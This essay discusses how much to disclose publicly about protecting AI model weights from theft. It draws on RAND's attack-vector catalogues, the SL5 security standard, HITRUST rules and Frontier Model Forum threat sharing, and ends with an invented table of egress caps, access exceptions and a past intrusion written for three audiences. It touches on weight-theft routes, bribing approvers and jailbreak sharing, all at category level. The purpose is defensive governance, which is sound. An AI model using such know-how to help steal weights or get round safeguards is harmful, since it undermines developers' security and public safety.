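Inspectors and reviewers can read sensitive details in private, but someone still has to write a public version. Researchers and security staff have published hundreds of pages on how to protect weights, and no thief is known to have used them. Three of the longest documents show roughly how much an author can safely say.

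### What the long public documents have in common

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, which lists 38 attack vectors. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists, so they must have known a good deal about real defences and attacks. RAND published their combined judgement without exposing any one company. It scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against a hypothetical average technology company with only basic security. Readers can learn from the scores which attacks experts take seriously, but not whether any of them would work on OpenAI or Anthropic.

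RAND also looked for past cases of each attack. The famous breaches it mentions, at Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies, had been in the press for years. For a few advanced techniques used by states, several experts said that real cases existed but the evidence wasn't public. RAND listed those techniques anyway, and gave similar public examples where it had no direct evidence. Readers therefore learn that a technique probably works, but not when it was used or against whom.

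RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier list. Six are new, mainly because people can give away a research idea in ways, such as a chat at a party, that don't work for a file of several terabytes. RAND held a workshop with 20 experts, then asked the participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to look for missing, redundant or wrongly described items. An author could easily also ask reviewers like these which sentence they would least like a thief to read.

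The third document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is a first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It has ten families of controls, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains, and builds on a public catalogue from the American standards agency NIST. Its rules for buildings are quite specific. The most secure areas can have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two authorised people must be present there at all times.

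The standard is much less specific about settings. It requires an organisation to use hardware to cap how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, but lets the organisation choose the cap based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Readers, including would-be thieves, can therefore learn what the cap is for without learning the limit any organisation has set, even if every developer adopts the standard.

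Thiergart and colleagues say the draft is incomplete: "Many other security controls are necessary for SL5". They left those for later versions because they wanted to start with measures that take years to prepare, not because the rest were dangerous to describe. They also put the thresholds for monitoring staff in a separate document, but the reference list gives a public web address for it, so they don't seem to be keeping the thresholds secret. An author who leaves something out for security reasons should say so, because readers will otherwise assume it was for lack of space or time.

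The authors still discuss weaknesses. The SL5 Task Force says on its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at frontier AI companies doesn't reach SL5 and probably won't before AI can automate AI research. That is alarming and worth knowing, but it doesn't identify a weak control at any company. Thiergart and colleagues also say that commercial AI chips lack some protections they want, and cite the chip maker's own papers.

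All three documents stick to kinds of attack, public cases and goals. They leave out any AI developer's own settings, exceptions and gaps.

### Does a catalogue help the wrong people?

A critic could say that publishing a list of 38 ways to steal weights still helps attackers. An intelligence agency would learn little from it, but a weaker attacker might not have thought of half the methods. RAND says that even some senior security experts don't know about certain tools or assume they wouldn't work, so presumably some attackers don't know about them either. The feasibility scores could also create an attention hazard by showing attackers which routes experts find most promising.

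But knowing about an attack doesn't make someone able to carry it out. RAND judged eight of the 38 attacks infeasible for everyone below the top two classes of attacker. The list includes "military takeover", which an amateur can't carry out just by reading about it. RAND's 2026 report also found several attacks that even the weakest attackers could manage, mostly because defenders make mistakes such as leaving passwords exposed, but amateurs have known about these attacks for decades. RAND also points out that each item is a single technique, and that a real operation usually combines several.

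Publishing a list of attack categories probably does the most harm by helping moderately capable attackers, such as a criminal group that could carry out a technique but hadn't considered it. An AI model might help such a group turn a category into a plan. But it could also suggest the category, so taking RAND's list off the internet would achieve very little.

Defenders gain more from the same list than thieves do because they have to cover every route, while a thief needs only one. A company that has overlooked three of the 38 routes can use the list to find and block them. A thief who already knows ten routes gains much less from learning three more. Lawmakers need the list too, since they can't ask a company how it deals with bribery or compromised suppliers if they have never thought of either. The EU code suggests RAND's report as a standard for comparison, which it couldn't do if RAND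 had kept the report private.

The case for publishing a catalogue of attack categories is therefore strong, but it weakens as the entries become more detailed. Instructions for each of the 38 attacks would be of great use to the criminal group and almost none to a lawmaker.

### Rules that tell companies to say less

Some existing rules push companies towards silence. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the advice mentioned earlier to limit public information about a company's machine-learning technology. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, has a matching requirement and cites ATLAS as one of the sources behind it. It applies to AI systems that use models with a confidential design. The company must limit the release of specific information on eight subjects:

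- the design of the whole system
- the data used to train and test confidential models
- the data that the system looks up while answering
- the algorithms behind confidential models
- the architecture of those models
- tools such as agents and plugins
- safety and security checkpoints
- the teams that develop and support the system

The last two matter most for weight theft, and they match the earlier ranking, which put exceptions and administrators' names near the top.

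HITRUST's assessors examine the company's policy and what it has released. But the requirement doesn't define how much is too much, and a company that published nothing would pass easily. One suggested measure only counts the AI systems for which the company has or hasn't released technical details. Large developers in California must publicly describe how they secure their unreleased weights, so they need a rule about what to say as well as what to leave out. The word "specific" allows both, since a company can announce two-party control without saying who the approvers are.

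In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that AI companies should publish explicit policies on hazardous information. Outsiders could then compare how strict the companies are, hold them responsible for leaks and see how the policies change. Kembery suggests borrowing from existing practice, such as the assessments that European privacy law requires before some uses of personal data.

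Kembery found one example, a policy that the AI company Conjecture published in 2022. It set out levels of secrecy but left an "appointed infohazard coordinator" to decide which technologies belonged at each level, with no way to hold the coordinator accountable for a mistake. Kembery doubted that this would work in a larger company. Anthropic's four grounds for redaction now serve part of the same purpose, but they cover only its risk reports and leave the company almost as much discretion.

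Kembery was mainly worried about ways to bypass a model's safeguards or bring out hidden abilities, and about the weights themselves. A policy based on those hazards alone would not cover alarm thresholds or lists of administrators. For weight security, a company could start with the kinds of detail ranked earlier, specify who may approve the release of each kind, and give staff someone to appeal to. It could publish the whole policy at little risk, because the policy would name only kinds of detail.

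The policy should also cover what employees say. The experts at RAND's workshop on algorithmic insights worried most about people, including employees who unintentionally give away sensitive research in casual conversation or at conferences. An engineer who would never email a network diagram to a stranger may still sketch one for a colleague from another firm.

### Checking a draft

A policy can't settle every sentence, so an author also needs a way to check a particular draft. These five steps combine practices from nuclear security, software and AI, and are not a published standard:

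1. Name the reader, and the decision that the text should help them make.
2. Find the least detail that serves that decision.
3. Check whether the detail is already public, how long it will stay true, and what it adds to other published facts.
4. Ask a security specialist to try to use the draft.
5. Mark what you removed, and say why.

Writers often include security details simply because they know them, which is why the first step matters. A senator deciding whether to fund inspections needs to know whether companies can stop foreign states from stealing weights, but knowing an alarm's threshold wouldn't change the senator's vote. Deciding whether to trust a company is also a decision, so this step doesn't rule out writing for the general public.

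A writer can find the least detail a reader needs by removing a detail and asking whether the reader would decide differently without it. Often a less specific version is enough, such as "fewer than 50 people" instead of a list of names, but it has to be true. "Two people must approve all access to the weights" is false if the company allows exceptions. Adding "with limited exceptions" corrects it and reveals almost nothing to a thief.

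A fact on page 340 of a planning application is public, but few people know it, and repeating it in a widely read report could still help a thief. If a detail will soon be out of date, writers can often wait until then to publish it. Details that stay accurate for years need more caution.

The hardest details to catch are those that are exploitable only in combination with others, because no author remembers everything their organisation has published. A company could give an AI model the draft along with its past reports, job advertisements and talks, and ask what they reveal together. It should do this on a system it controls, because pasting a sensitive draft into an outside service discloses it.

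For the fourth step, the specialist should be someone who didn't help write the draft. Before reading it, they write down how they would attack the organisation, including what they would try first, what they wouldn't bother with and whom they would approach. Then they read the draft and revise their notes. If the notes barely change, the draft reveals little that would help an attacker. The notes need more protection than the draft because they amount to a plan of attack.

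A single specialist will miss some usable details. If each specialist has a 60 percent chance of spotting a given detail, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of two working separately will spot it. The author can apply the earlier formula to any detail that still seems risky and useful.

When authors mark what they removed, they should state the kind of detail, the reason for removing it, the name or job of whoever decided, and a date for reviewing the decision. A single note for the whole document is sometimes safer than a mark at each gap, as with the unnamed caveats in Anthropic's August report. If the author has replaced a detail with general wording, no gap is visible, so readers can learn of the change only from a note.

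All this takes hours, so nobody will do it for every email. It makes sense for documents that leave the organisation and for internal ones that collect many details in one place.

### Three facts, each written three ways

As an invented example, suppose a company wants to describe an egress limit, an exception to an access rule and a past break-in.

| | For the public | For an external reviewer | For the security team |
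|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | "We cap how fast data can leave the servers that hold our weights. We chose the cap on the assumption that a thief would compress the weights first." | "Hardware enforces the cap. A full copy would take about 200 days, or about 12 if a thief compressed it sixteenfold." | "The cap is 10 gigabytes a day, and the alarm goes off at 4. Review both numbers on 1 March." |
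| Exception | "Two people must approve access to the weights, with limited exceptions. Staff used the exceptions nine times last year." | "Staff may skip the second approval in a declared emergency. A manager checked all nine cases within two days." | "The on-call lead can declare an emergency for up to four hours. Send the log to the duty manager the next morning." |
| Past incident | "In March an intruder used a contractor's login to enter our network. The intruder did not reach the weights, and we have fixed the fault at all our offices." | "The contractor had left in January, but the login still worked. One office will have the same fault until 30 June." | "Case 31 lists every system the intruder entered. Replace the login system at the second office by 30 June." |

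The public is deciding whether to trust the company with a dangerous model, and the reviewer judges whether the public version is fair. The security team needs the numbers and names to run the controls.

It would be a mistake to tell the public that stealing the model would take 200 days. If the company has also published the model's size, 2 terabytes, anyone can divide the size by the time to get the cap on outgoing data. The claim is also misleading because it ignores compression. The reviewer sees the figures with and without compression, and can object if the company advertises only the better one. The reviewer doesn't need the alarm threshold, and can ask instead for the results of a test that set the alarm off.

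The public can follow the number of exceptions from year to year. If it rises from nine to 90, something has gone wrong, and people can ask about it without knowing what the exceptions are. The reviewer has to know that the exceptions are for emergencies, because those are easier to defend than exceptions for convenience. Only the security team needs to know who can declare an emergency, since a thief would try to deceive or bribe that person.

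The company should tell the reviewer about the break-in now but wait until July to publish the public sentence. One office will still have the fault until 30 June, so before then the sentence would be false and would tell a thief what kind of fault to look for. This problem is easy to miss if different departments write the three versions and never compare them. An engineer who reads the public version should find it incomplete but true.

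### When to tell people, and whom

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws follows the same order, with publication after the fix, but a regulator may need to know much sooner. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if the rules assume the company already understands the cause. The concern is reasonable, though the forum's members are companies that would have to file the reports. The EU code avoids the problem by letting companies explain the root cause later.

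Waiting for a fix makes less sense when an attack is still going on and other companies may be next. If a developer discovers that a criminal group is trying to bribe its contractors, it should warn its rivals that day, preferably without alerting the criminals, which it can do through a closed group.

The main one for frontier developers is the forum's own. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The forum has tried the system out among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

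- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers and attack vectors
- model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

A warning about attempts to steal weights would belong in the second group. Companies may use what they receive only for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as improving their monitoring or preparing for an incident. The forum says it also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, without which a company's lawyers might reasonably refuse to let it share anything with a competitor.

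The forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. It wants rules that don't make a company file an official report merely because it shared a warning, since that requirement would lead companies to share less. This is probably right for near misses and vague suspicions, but it shouldn't let companies hide an actual theft from a regulator.

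According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The forum has used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could be either harmless or dangerous. It also plans to share some tools that are too hazardous to publish, and to include frontier companies that aren't members. By May 2026 it was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

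Neither account gives the number of warnings the companies exchanged or describes a case involving stolen weights. The forum has good reason to keep the warnings secret, but it could safely publish how many warnings members sent in total, how quickly the others received them and how many led to a change. Those numbers would be almost useless to a thief and would show whether the agreement was working.

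Closed groups are better suited to secrets that are sensitive only briefly, such as news of a live attack, than to a list of administrators that will stay accurate for years. If ten people at each of the six companies read a warning, the earlier rate of 1 percent per person per year gives a 45 percent chance that at least one of them leaks it within a year. If the warning is sensitive for only a week, the chance of a leak in that time is about 1 percent.

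A public warning is sometimes better than a private one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), an advisory issued in September, carries a marking that lets anyone share it. It names the six firms and describes their routes to American models, including cloud providers and resellers. The firms already knew their own methods, and many of the businesses that could help block them were outside any closed group. The agencies still took a risk, because other firms could copy the methods and the six could work out what investigators had noticed. A public warning about weight theft would less often justify that risk, because so few organisations hold frontier weights that a private message can reach nearly all of them.
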